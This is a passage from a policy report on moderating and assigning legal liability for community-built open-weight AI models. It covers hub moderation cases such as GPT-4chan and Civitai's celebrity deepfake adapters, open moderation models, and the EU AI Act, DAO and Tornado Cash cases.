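| Platform where people post outputs | Delete posts, ban accounts | Images that people keep or send privately |

### How hubs judge a model

A hub has to moderate models that can generate new content, whereas a social network moderates finished posts. Software that fills in the missing part of a holiday photo can also make a fake nude image of the person in it. *Moderating model marketplaces* (Gorwa and Veale, 2023) examines how Hugging Face, GitHub (which hosts code) and Civitai (which specialises in image-generating models) handle this problem.

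A hub might act against a model on any of three grounds: what its maker intended, what people have done with it, or what it could do. A hub can easily check intentions by reading titles and descriptions, but a maker can leave out the real purpose. To learn what people have done with a model, the hub has to track how it is used on other sites. A rule based on what a model could do would catch the most harm, but taken literally it would ban nearly every general-purpose image model.

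GitHub's moderation has had uneven results. In 2019 it removed copies of DeepNude, an app that undressed women in photographs, but several were still on the site or back on it in late 2023. In 2021 it took down code that demonstrated flaws in Microsoft's email software. Security researchers objected because they routinely publish such code once a fix is available, and because Microsoft owns GitHub. After consulting its users, GitHub adopted a narrower rule against using its servers to deliver malicious software during an attack.

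Hubs often make a model harder to use instead of removing it. They switch off the demo, require a login, hide the model from search results or make users accept terms. Gorwa and Veale think these measures mainly put off casual users, because anyone who downloads the model can run it elsewhere. They suggest that collecting contact details without checking them may be little more than "friction theatre".

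### GPT-4chan

Hugging Face faced its first big moderation dispute in June 2022. Yannic Kilcher, a Swiss researcher with a YouTube channel, had fine-tuned EleutherAI's GPT-J on more than 130 million posts from the politics board of 4chan, a forum notorious for far-right hate. He let the model, GPT-4chan, post more than 30,000 messages on the board without telling its users, then uploaded the weights to Hugging Face.

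Hugging Face had no policy that covered the case. Its chief executive called the experiment inappropriate but was at first willing to keep the model online with more warnings and without the demo. Critics wanted stricter limits. In the discussion on the model's page, *ykilcher/gpt-4chan*, one proposed copying the rules for some medical datasets, which require researchers to pass an ethics course before getting access. A defender of the model asked for one concrete harm that people could not also cause with GPT-J or a list of swear words.

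Hugging Face then blocked downloads indefinitely. In Kilcher's thread *Conditions for availability*, a staff member explained that the company had found no licence or access check that would restrict the model to research. He also admitted that Kilcher had contacted the company weeks before the release and that it should have asked him to wait.

The block came too late to contain the model. People had already downloaded it more than a thousand times, according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *GPT-4chan*, and others were sharing it on file-sharing networks. Hugging Face also told Kilcher to delete the checksums on the model's page, because they showed that copies existed elsewhere. A hub that removes a model may therefore also remove the means of verifying copies, which is another reason for a community to publish its checksums widely.

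### Counting models of real people

In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) counted 34,439 models on Civitai that uploaders had tagged "Celebrity". Users had downloaded them 14.9 million times since November 2022. Uploaders added almost 2,400 in December 2024 alone. Four-fifths were adapters, which take little data or computing power to make. Some makers had used as few as 20 photographs of a person, and according to one tutorial, training would take 15 minutes on a consumer graphics card.

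The team then looked more closely at models based on two popular families, Stable Diffusion and Flux. About 2,080 of these were for depicting real people, and 96% of those depicted women. Civitai hosted 1,884 and Hugging Face hosted 197. Not all the subjects of the "Celebrity" models were famous. One had fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

Hawkins and colleagues relied on the models' names, tags and descriptions and made no images themselves. They counted the available models, but not the images people made with them or how many of those images were sexual. About 15% of the "Celebrity" models were tagged "sexy", and only 77 were tagged "nude". Uploaders had a reason to be discreet, because Civitai banned suggestive images of real people. But it had no clear rule against models that could make such images, so an uploader could comply by posting modest sample pictures.

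Uploading was also concentrated. One user had posted 975 of the models, so Civitai could have removed a noticeable share of the total by banning a few accounts.

### Civitai and the payment companies

Civitai began with almost no moderation. Its staff said they had copied their terms of service and that "none of us are lawyers". Its suppliers were the first to force changes. In 2023, OctoML generated images for Civitai's users on rented Amazon servers. OctoML executives said some of the images "could be categorized as child pornography", according to 404 Media's *Civitai and OctoML Introduce Radical New Measures to Stop Abuse*. OctoML added filters and later dropped Civitai, and Civitai looked for another host.

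Payment companies had a much larger effect. 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers* reported that in April 2025 Civitai banned depictions of incest, self-harm, hypnosis, guns pointed at people and several fetishes. The changes did not satisfy its card processor. Civitai's *Credit Card Payments Pausing May 23, 2025* told users that the processor was ending its service, and an update added that the processor had left a day early without warning.

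Civitai's *Policy Update* (2025) then announced the removal of all models and images of real people, even harmless ones such as fan art of Harrison Ford as Indiana Jones. Civitai mentioned new laws, including the American Take It Down Act, but said it had to make the change that week to continue talks with payment companies. The Take It Down Act concerns intimate images, so it did not require Civitai to remove the fan art.

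After years of criticism had failed, payment companies got Civitai to act within weeks. But Civitai gave uploaders a short period before deletion, and users organised to save the models. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reported that they had put more than 5,000 on Hugging Face by July. When journalists asked about the models, Hugging Face invited people to report any that broke its rules. Its executives had earlier written that responsibility for deepfake pornography "lies with society as a whole", according to Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*.

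In October 2025 Civitai opened a separate site that accepts card payments and has no sexual content. The original site still allows sexual content but not models of real people.

### What hubs could test for

Hugging Face also runs some models itself, through online tools called Spaces, where it has the powers of a host. In July 2026, *Unmoderated by Design* (Bouchaud and Semenzin, 2026), a report for the European nonprofit AI Forensics, examined whether Hugging Face used those powers. Seven of nine leading image-editing tools undressed a woman in a photograph when the researchers asked in plain words. Only 3% of the audited tools had any moderation, according to *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds* (Stan, 2026). The audit relied partly on an AI judge and left out private tools. Two days after the press reported the findings, Senator Maggie Hassan, the senior Democrat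 on the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee, sent Hugging Face a letter questioning its protection of women and children (Joint Economic Committee, 2026).

Stan reported that the EU was close to banning apps that undress people in images. Such a ban reaches application makers, but it may miss general editing tools that do the same thing on request. A hub can test for this directly. In August, AI Forensics built a prototype that automatically found Hugging Face Spaces able to make such images. Hugging Face could therefore judge these tools by what they do instead of waiting for complaints.

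Moderators generally cannot use this method to find models made to produce images of child abuse, because making such an image is a serious crime. *Detecting inappropriate material used to train AI image generation models* (2026) proposes examining a model's weights and internal activity for signs that someone fine-tuned it on abuse images, without generating any. The idea still needs controlled experiments, and for now hubs depend largely on names, descriptions and reports. Hawkins and colleagues cite Civitai's statement that it had blocked 400 attempts to upload models optimised to produce such images and was removing five to ten a month. They found no models on the site that openly offered realistic images of children. This suggests that a hub can enforce a rule when it tries, though uploaders may have hidden what their models were for.

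British law may already cover some of these models. Gorwa and Veale point out that its ban on computer-made indecent images of children includes data that can be converted into such images, and they think a generative model could count as such data in some circumstances. A bill that the British government introduced in February 2025 included a specific offence of making, possessing or supplying an image generator designed to produce these images.

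### A moderator that any host can install

A small host that can't write its own classifiers or employ a team of reviewers can run a separate moderation model beside the main one. Older moderation models learned a fixed list of forbidden categories, so changing the rules meant retraining them. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-safeguard instead takes a written policy along with each question or answer, and returns a judgement with its reasoning. The host's software can then allow the message, block it or send it to a person. OpenAI published versions with 20 billion and 120 billion weights, and the smaller one can run on a single graphics card.

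*PAM* (2025), which presents a method for training rival filters, reports F1 scores for the smaller version on seven sets of test cases. F1 combines the share of violations that the model catches with the share of its alarms that are correct, and a perfect score is 1. The model averaged 0.81, with scores ranging from 0.69 to 0.93.

A model with a score of 0.81 can still wrongly flag many harmless messages. Suppose half the test cases were violations, and the model caught 81% of them while 81% of its flags were correct. It would have wrongly flagged 19% of the harmless cases. At the same rates, a host with a million messages, of which 1,000 broke the rules, would catch 810 violations and wrongly flag about 190,000 harmless messages. Test cases are often deliberately difficult, so a real host should get far fewer false flags, but banning users based on the model's flags alone would still be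 unwise.

The computation needed for moderation is becoming less of an obstacle. Moderation models that write out their reasoning can be slow, which delays every message. *RealGuard* (2026) replaces most of the written reasoning with internal calculations and cuts the number of reasoning tokens by a factor of 82 to 167.

### One policy, many hosts

Because the policy is ordinary text, a community could write one and let each host adapt it. A sexual health charity could allow explicit questions that a school would block, and neither would have to retrain the moderation model. *CourtGuard* (2026) investigates this kind of policy swapping. The community should publish test cases with the policy, because two moderation models may apply the same rule differently.

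Members could also help with moderation. Civitai's *From Regex to Real-Time* (2025) describes a game in which users rate images, producing millions of ratings a month. Staff use the ratings to find mistakes in the automatic system, and they test each policy change on hundreds of images before adopting it. In April 2025 they added categories for payment companies within hours, which would have taken weeks with their old system. This is the company's own favourable account, but the method would suit a community well.

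A host that ignores the policy altogether is a harder problem. Mastodon, a social network of independently run servers, partly addresses this by letting each server set its own rules and block others. When the far-right site Gab adopted Mastodon's software in 2019, many servers blocked it, so Gab's users could not reach users on those servers. A host that drops a community's policy would lose nothing comparable, since it can run the model without other hosts' cooperation.

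The community does control the model's name. It could let a host advertise the official model only if the host kept a short set of core rules, such as a ban on sexual images of real people without their consent, and published any other changes it made. Hosts could then moderate most subjects differently, and customers could see the differences. A host that refused these terms could still run the weights under another name.

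### When moderators become censors

Local choice appeals to people who have seen how hubs and payment companies use their power. In 2023 Hugging Face removed a model that could generate singing in Xi Jinping's voice. Gorwa and Veale found that staff had relied on the voice software's licence, which prohibited "religious and political activities". Hugging Face partly redacted the removal request and did not say until after press coverage that a rights holder had sent it. It also removed a model named after Winnie the Pooh, a nickname Xi's critics use for him, without publishing any request. Nobody outside the company can tell whether the Chinese government was involved. In 2021 GitHub received a similar demand from China, published it in full and apparently refused to remove the material worldwide.

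When political censorship is built into a model's weights, users still have a copy they can retrain. People who never downloaded a model before a hub removed it have no such copy and may not know what they have lost.

Payment companies explain their decisions even less. 404 Media's *Massive Creator Platform Fansly Bans Furries* reports that Fansly, a site for adult performers, banned much content featuring human-like animal characters because payment companies had classed some of it as simulated bestiality. 404 Media's *Stripe Forbids Sex Work But Profits From Non-Consensual Porn* cites a trade association's finding that nearly a quarter of adult workers and businesses reported being banned by the payment company Stripe. It also accuses Stripe of handling payments for AI sites that exploit those workers' images. If that is right, Stripe's rules blocked lawful work without stopping abuse.

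These companies may choose their customers, and few people would want them to fund child abuse. But because there are so few of them, a site that loses one processor may find that the others impose the same terms. Its users have no vote, no published reasons and usually no appeal. Gorwa and Veale suggest that model hubs could enforce only licences from an approved list and use standard forms that set out what evidence a complaint needs. They also point to the million-dollar fund that GitHub created, after wrongly removing a popular video downloader, to help developers contest copyright claims. Payment companies have no equivalent. A community can reduce its exposure to them by offering the weights free of charge and accepting bank transfers for hosting, as Civitai planned to do when it lost card payments.

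### Victims with nobody to appeal to

More local choice means that a woman who finds an adapter trained on her photographs has more people to persuade. She has to find every hub that offers the file and complain to each one. Even if all of them remove it, anyone who has already downloaded it can keep making pictures of her.

The law helps her more once someone posts the pictures. The Take It Down Act gives platforms 48 hours to remove sexual deepfakes, according to CaraComp's *Deepfake Nudes* (2026), and 48 US states have their own laws. Bradbury's *12 celebrity deepfake websites seized by Manhattan DA* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the Manhattan district attorney seized twelve websites with deepfake videos of about 1,200 people. But Open Measures' *4chan Users Are Sharing Tools and Tips for Homebrewing AI Deepfake Porn* finds that some users are learning to make such images in private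 as the penalties for sharing grow.

A central operator does not guarantee better moderation. xAI gave its Grok image tool a "spicy" mode with fewer limits on adult content, and people used Grok to make sexualised pictures of young women and girls, which they posted on X. But Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, had a company to pursue, and it acted against X in January 2026, according to Open Terms Archive's *X focuses its automated enforcement on child protection in the UK*. No single company could have switched off every copy of Stable Diffusion, even if a regulator had ordered it to.

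The case for local choice is strong for satire, adult fiction and research on hate speech, which one company's rules could block everywhere at once. It is very weak for a model made to produce fake nude images of a particular person, since no host has a good reason to offer one. A community could run a single desk for reporting such models. A victim would complain once, trained reviewers would check the claim, and every hub and host that used the community's name would have to remove the file. Hubs and hosts could recognise exact copies by their checksums, but an uploader could evade this check by changing one weight. Reviewers would therefore have to keep looking for altered versions, and they would have no power over private copies.

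## Who is legally answerable

A person who gets a harmful model taken down may still want compensation, and a regulator may want to fine whoever was at fault. Most of the laws they could use put duties on a product's developer or the company that operates it. In a community project, one group may collect the data, strangers may lend the chips, an informal committee may publish the weights, and people in other countries may modify and host them.

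### One wrong dose

Suppose volunteers in a dozen countries train a general model called Heron, and a group of organisers in Canada uploads it to an American hub. A programmer in Brazil fine-tunes Heron to answer medical questions and accidentally makes it less likely to give warnings about doses. A firm in Singapore hosts her version. A French company pays the host for access and sells an app for people caring for elderly relatives. A woman in Lyon follows the app's advice and gives her father ten times the correct dose of a heart drug, and he spends a month in hospital.

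The father's simplest claim is against the French company. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. He would have to show that the app was defective and that the defect injured him, but not that the company was careless. If the technology makes a defect excessively hard to prove, the court can presume one.

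The directive exempts free and open-source software that people develop or supply outside a commercial activity. This probably protects the Canadian organisers and the Brazilian programmer, if none of them earned money from Heron. The French company is not exempt, because a business that builds free software into its product is also liable for defects in that software. The father could still sue the organisers and the programmer for negligence, but he would have to prove that they failed to take reasonable care and that this failure injured him.

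| Party | What it decided | Obstacle to the father's claim |
|---|---|---|
| People who wrote the training text | What to write | Nobody can trace the dose to one text |
| Owners of the training computers | Whether to lend them | They did not choose the data or behaviour, unless they voted on them |
| Organisers in Canada | Data, tests and release | They published a general model, which someone else then changed |
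| Hub | Whether to store the file | EU law generally protects storage sites until they know of something illegal |
| Programmer in Brazil | Medical fine-tuning | She is abroad, unpaid and perhaps anonymous |
| Host in Singapore | Which version to run, and with what filters | It may not have known what the app was for |
| App company in France | What the app could say, and who checked it | Few, unless the company is bankrupt |

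A French court would probably hear the case, since the injury happened in France, but the father would need courts in Brazil or Canada to enforce a judgment there.

This case is easy because an app company is involved. If a criminal instead used a private copy of Heron to shut down a hospital's computers, there would be no seller to sue. The criminal would be liable, but the hospital might never find him, and its lawyers would then consider suing the people who published the model.

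### Who counts as the provider in Europe

The EU AI Act sets duties that apply whether or not anyone has come to harm. Its rules for general-purpose models, which can do a wide range of tasks, apply to the "provider". The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) interpret this as a person or body that develops a model, or has others develop it, and places it on the EU market under its own name or trademark. This applies even if the model is free or the provider is based outside the EU. When someone uploads weights to a public hub, the provider is the uploader rather than the hub.

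As a rough guide, a model counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. Covenant-72B took about 4.8 × 10²³. INTELLECT-1 and Pluralis-8B are below the threshold, so the rules for general-purpose models probably don't apply to them. A project could also argue that it is exempt because the Act covers only models supplied "in the course of a commercial activity". Unpaid volunteers might persuade a court of this, but a network that sells a token would find it much harder.

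An open-source licence removes some of a provider's duties, as the European Commission's *General FAQ* sets out:

| Duty | Qualifying open-source model | Other general-purpose model | Model with systemic risk, open or closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow a copyright policy, including opt-outs | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Publish a summary of the training data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Keep technical records for regulators | No | Yes | Yes |
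| Give documentation to companies that build on the model | No | Yes | Yes |
| Appoint an EU representative, if based elsewhere | No | Yes | Yes |
| Assess and reduce serious risks, report incidents and secure the model | No | No | Yes |

To qualify for the exemption, a provider must publish the weights and let anyone use, change and share them without payment. GLM-5.2's MIT licence would meet this condition, but Kimi K3 would not, because large hosts need a separate agreement with Moonshot. According to the European Commission (2025), a provider also loses the exemption if it requires users to hand over personal data for any purpose except security, or if people can use the model only through the provider's own paid site. A licence may forbid uses that seriously threaten safety or fundamental rights, so a community that banned police surveillance with its model might still qualify.

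The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk, meaning a danger large enough to affect the whole EU market, if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Covenant-72B would have needed about 23 trillion tokens to reach that threshold, 21 times the number it was trained on. Kimi K3 would have needed only about 16 trillion, because it uses more weights for each token. Alibaba trained the much smaller Qwen3 on 36 trillion, so K3 is probably over the threshold. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if it is as capable as the most advanced ones.

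A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that its model will cross the threshold. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* (2025) adds that the provider's estimate of the computation must be accurate to within 30%. The organisers of an ordinary decentralised run can calculate this estimate from the model's size and the number of training tokens. Nobody could do so for a contest like Teutonic-I, where the entrants kept no public record of how much they trained. Dividing a run among many owners does not reduce the computation that legally counts toward the threshold, but it makes the total harder to check.

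The security duty is poorly suited to open weights. It requires providers of systemic-risk models to protect both the model and the machines it runs on, partly to prevent theft. Preventing theft of the weights serves no purpose once a community has published them, and the community can't secure the computers its volunteers keep at home.

### When a modifier becomes a provider

Someone who modifies a model becomes the provider of the new version only if the change is significant. The Commission's rough test is whether the modification used more than a third of the computation that went into the original. If the modifier can't find out or estimate the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10²³ operations, or a third of 10²⁵ for a model with systemic risk. A new provider usually has to document only its own changes, but if the original model posed systemic risk, it takes on the systemic-risk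 duties as well.

Computation is a poor guide to danger here. When O'Brien and colleagues attacked their filtered models, they used at most 305 million tokens of further training, compared with 550 billion in the original run. An attacker could repeat that 600 times and still use less than a third of the original amount. The Brazilian programmer would also fall far below a third.

The one-third figure in the guidelines is only indicative. The underlying question is whether the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, so the Commission could pursue someone who made a safe model dangerous using little computing power. But the guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

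### What a recall could reach

The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test models, require fixes and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). A volunteer project with no turnover could therefore be fined up to €15 million. Providers of models already on the market before 2 August 2025, such as DeepSeek's R1, have until August 2027 to comply.

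The AI Omnibus, an amending law, came into force on 27 July 2026. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains that it postponed most of the rules for high-risk uses of AI, some to December 2027 and others to August 2028. If regulators classed the Lyon app as a medical device, its maker would have until August 2028 to comply, though the father could still sue. The National Law Review notes that the duties for general-purpose models kept their original timetable. The Omnibus also added the expected ban on AI that digitally undresses people, which applies from 2 December 2026.

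Under Article 93 of the Act, the Commission may request that a provider restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it (European Commission, *Article 93*). The Act allows a fine for ignoring such a request. In EU product law, withdrawal means stopping further supply, while recall means getting back or disabling what customers already have.

Heron's organisers could withdraw the model by deleting their download page, asking the hub to remove the file, telling hosts to stop hosting it and cancelling the next version. They couldn't recall it, because they have no way to reach the copies people have already downloaded. Article 93 allows only measures that are "necessary and appropriate", so a court would be unlikely to uphold a fine for failing to recall the model. It might well uphold one if the organisers had left the download page up.

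### The provider of a decentralised run

If several people or organisations develop a model for a consortium, the Commission usually treats the coordinator as the provider, but it may treat the consortium as the provider instead, depending on the facts. This rule would settle who the provider is in most cases so far. Prime Intellect, Covenant AI and Pluralis each organised their own training runs, and the AI Alliance's nonprofit will host the models from Project Tapestry.

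Kryś and colleagues worry that a true peer-to-peer network might have "no obvious point of accountability". Under the Act's definition, a provider publishes under its own name or trademark. This suggests that a regulator would start with whoever holds the community's trademark and signing key, and that this holder would be the obvious one to sue. To avoid having a provider, a group would have to publish without a name or a key, and its users would have trouble knowing which version to trust.

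Identifying the provider may not be enough to enforce the law. An open-source provider outside the EU does not have to appoint a representative there unless its model poses systemic risk. The Commission could fine Heron's organisers in Canada, but it would struggle to collect the fine if they had no assets in Europe.

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, would affect fewer communities. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, about 200 times as many as Covenant-72B used. These developers must publish a report when they release a new model and notify the state of critical safety incidents. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation from these larger companies. The law creates no general right to sue for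 injuries, so it would not help the father in Lyon.

### What happened to crypto networks

American courts have dealt with software that its makers said they no longer controlled. The company bZeroX built a cryptocurrency trading system, then transferred control to a decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO), whose members vote with tokens. Latham & Watkins' *What's Next for DAOs in the Wake of the Ooki Decision* (2023) reports that the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) alleged a key aim of the transfer was to make the operation "enforcement-proof". The founders settled without admitting wrongdoing, and on the same day the CFTC sued the organisation, by then called Ooki DAO.

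The federal court for the Northern District of California found that Ooki DAO was an unincorporated association, a group that the law can treat as one body even though nobody registered it. Baker McKenzie's *Court Holds DAO May Be Sued as Person* (2023) reports that in June 2023 the court held that the DAO was a "person" that could break commodities law. The CFTC (2023) said the order imposed a $643,542 penalty and permanent trading bans, and also applied to companies that hosted the DAO's website or registered its domain name. The judge ruled by default because Ooki DAO never appeared in court. He considered briefs from four outside groups on whether the CFTC could sue the DAO, but nobody fully argued the DAO's defence to the charges.

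The CFTC defined Ooki's members as the token holders who had voted. In a separate California case, a judge went further and allowed a claim that a DAO was a general partnership to go forward. Proskauer's *From Code to Consequence* explains that, on this reasoning, anyone who held the relevant token at the time could be jointly and severally liable, so a victim could collect the whole sum from a single member. The judge ruled early in the case, before any trial, and the ruling depended on the DAO having no formal legal structure.

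A community that governs its model with token votes is in much the same legal position as Ooki. If voting makes someone a member, the most cautious people have a reason to stop, and low turnout makes it cheaper to buy enough votes to take control.

*Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* concerned Tornado Cash, a group of programs on the Ethereum blockchain that mixes people's cryptocurrency so that outsiders can't follow it. The US Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash in 2022 because North Korean hackers had used it to launder stolen money, and six other users sued. The sanctions laws let the government block "property" in which a foreign person has an interest. In November, the Fifth Circuit (2024), a federal appeals court, ruled that the core programs were not property because nobody could own them.

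The court reasoned that nobody could stop others from using the programs, because more than 1,000 volunteers had taken part in a procedure that permanently removed anyone's power to change or delete them. It also noted that even under the sanctions, the North Koreans could get their money out. The court treated Tornado Cash's changeable programs differently because its developers could disconnect them. In *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury*, Levy argues that the government can't use the same laws to ban Bitcoin, because no one controls that either. The Treasury lifted the sanctions on Tornado Cash in March 2025.

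The ruling did not protect the people who built Tornado Cash. In August 2025 a New York jury convicted Roman Storm, a co-founder, of conspiring to run an unlicensed money transmitting business. The jurors could not agree on two more serious charges, conspiracy to launder money and conspiracy to violate sanctions, according to Mayer Brown's *The Tornado Cash Trial's Mixed Verdict* (2025). As of August 2026, the judge had set a retrial on those charges for 26 April 2027 and had not yet ruled on Storm's request for an acquittal, according to The Block's *Tornado Cash developer Roman Storm's retrial pushed back to April 2027* (2026). The DeFi Education Fund, an industry advocacy group, notes that Storm must be sentenced on the existing conviction whatever the retrial's outcome.

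Published weights resemble the core Tornado Cash programs in that nobody can take them back or keep anyone from using them. The comparison is otherwise weak. Ethereum's computers jointly run one shared program, while each copy of a model is a file on a machine, where the owner can delete it or the police can seize it. A model also does nothing until someone runs it, and the government can sanction a host. The decision in *Van Loon* depended on the meaning of "property" in two sanctions laws, whereas the EU AI Act's rules depend on who placed a model on the market and export rules depend on who sent technology where, regardless of whether anyone owns the weights.

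Long's unextractable model would be closer to Tornado Cash in one way, because a network would keep it running without a central operator. But its contributors would hold credentials they could sell, earn money from its use and jointly control changes to it, so a court would probably find it much more like Ooki.

### Does letting go end responsibility?

People who give up control of a system also give up some responsibility for it, but not all. It would be unfair to punish Heron's organisers for failing to switch off a criminal's copy, since they can't. But they chose to publish the model while they still had full control of it, knowing that nobody could undo the decision. Özcan, in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, warns that without much better rules each new release is "another uncontrolled experiment on the public". On this view, the organisers should answer for what they knew and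 did before the release.

Negligence law has long dealt with people who lose control of something through their own choices. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a barge broke loose in New York harbour and sank with nobody on board. Its owner could do nothing once it was adrift, but the court held the owner partly at fault for leaving it unattended. Under Judge Learned Hand's formula, a person is careless if they fail to take a precaution when B < P × L, where B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of the harm it would prevent and L is the size of the loss.

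Filtering dangerous biology out of Heron's training data might cost 1% of a $1.6 million run, or $16,000. If the filter lowered the chance of a $1 billion disaster by one in 10,000, it would prevent $100,000 of harm on average, and skipping it would be careless. If it lowered the chance by only one in 100,000, the benefit would be $10,000, and the organisers could reasonably skip it. Nobody can currently estimate such probabilities to within a factor of ten, so a court could use the formula to frame the question but not to settle it.

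Defenders of open release reply that every general-purpose tool gets misused. *Responsibility follows control*, an essay on dri.es by Dries Buytaert, who founded the free website-building software Drupal, makes this case. The essay argues that if someone used Drupal to run a fraudulent site, the site's owner would be responsible, not the project. If foreseeable misuse were enough to make a toolmaker liable, the makers of knives, cars and web browsers would all be liable.

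Buytaert would still hold developers responsible for testing and for the decision to release, distributors for a file's origin and integrity, product builders for what a system may do, and users for deliberate misuse. He also accepts that the release of a catastrophic model could be the last moment anyone had meaningful control. He argues that a government should block publication only if there is clear evidence that the model would make mass-casualty harm much easier and that a ban would meaningfully reduce the danger. As of July 2026, he had seen no public evidence of an open-weight model that dangerous.

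The comparison with tools is convincing for the wrong dose in Lyon, where two other parties changed the model and chose how to use it. It is much less convincing if the developer's own tests show that a model can help a novice make a biological weapon. A knife maker knows only that some customer may stab someone, but this developer knows which rare and terrible harm the model makes easier, and can leave the knowledge out or keep the weights private. Releasing a safeguard later would not stop a criminal, who would not install it, whereas Drupal's security team can send repairs to site owners who want them.

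Even so, a victim would find the case hard to win. Courts often hold that a deliberate crime breaks the link between someone's earlier carelessness and the harm, unless the risk of that crime is what made the conduct careless. The developer would also argue that the attacker could have used Kimi instead. That argument is a good reason for a government to consider marginal risk, but it may be weaker in court, because a supplier whose product did the damage is not always excused just because the attacker could have used another supplier's.

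A judge would also need a standard of care, and the industry has none for open release. The Centre for Future Generations' *Response to the European Open Digital Ecosystem Strategy* points out that one company may freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous. Özcan and colleagues found the same lack of common standards across the EU, the United States, China and Britain. A community that set its own release threshold and published its tests would have good evidence that it took care. If it ignored a bad result, however, the victim's lawyers could use those tests as good evidence that it was negligent.

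### Giving victims someone to sue

A community can clarify its legal position by forming an entity, such as a foundation or cooperative, which can own the trademark, sign contracts and appear in court. Members usually aren't liable for the entity's debts, a protection that Ooki's members lacked. Since 2024, Wyoming has let decentralised groups of at least 100 people act as nonprofit associations with a separate legal existence. If the entity has no money, however, it still protects its members but can't compensate anyone they injure.

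Naming a steward would give someone defined duties. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act created this role for organisations that support open-source software used in commercial products. They must have a security policy and cooperate with regulators, but regulators can't fine them. A steward for Heron could run tests before each release, hold the signing key, receive reports of harm and warn hosts about faults. This role would suit a volunteer project better than a €15 million fine, but it would not pay the father's hospital bills.

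Insurance could pay claims for harm caused by the model. If an insurer expected one €5 million claim every thousand years, the average cost would be €5,000 a year, or €2.50 each for 2,000 members, before the insurer's expenses and profit. But nobody has enough experience of such claims to trust the estimate, and no ordinary policy could cover the damage from an epidemic. Published weights also carry a risk that never ends, since a copy could cause harm ten years after the community closed and stopped paying premiums. The insurer would also set conditions on training and release, which would give another company a say in how the community runs its model.

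Legal duties on hosts would help more victims, because commercial hosts have customers, income and an address. A law could require them to keep records, carry insurance, act on complaints and check that the weights match the community's official version. Hosts can also stop running a faulty version within minutes, which the organisers can't do. But the duties should cover only what a host controls, so hosts should not have to guarantee that the weights contain no hidden flaw.

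| Remedy | What a victim gains | What it leaves uncovered | Risk to the community's independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal entity | A defendant in a known country | Claims larger than its funds | A government can order or fine it |
| Named steward | A place to report harm and get faults fixed | Compensation | The steward may gain too much power |
| Insurance | Money | Catastrophes and very old copies | Insurers may dictate terms |
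| Duties on hosts | A company that can pay and can stop the service | Private copies | Hosts may drop the model |

The best combination for a project like Heron is ordinary insurance, a foundation with a named steward, and legal duties on the companies that make money from running the model. None of these would help a hospital attacked by someone using a private copy of the model. Only governments could compensate victims on that scale, perhaps from a fund that large developers and hosts paid into.

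A foundation would also give a hostile government a legal entity to send orders to. The community could protect itself by keeping only the trademark and the money in the foundation, while members in other countries held the weights, data and code. The model would then remain available even if a ruinous fine closed the foundation, but anyone it later harmed would have nobody to sue.
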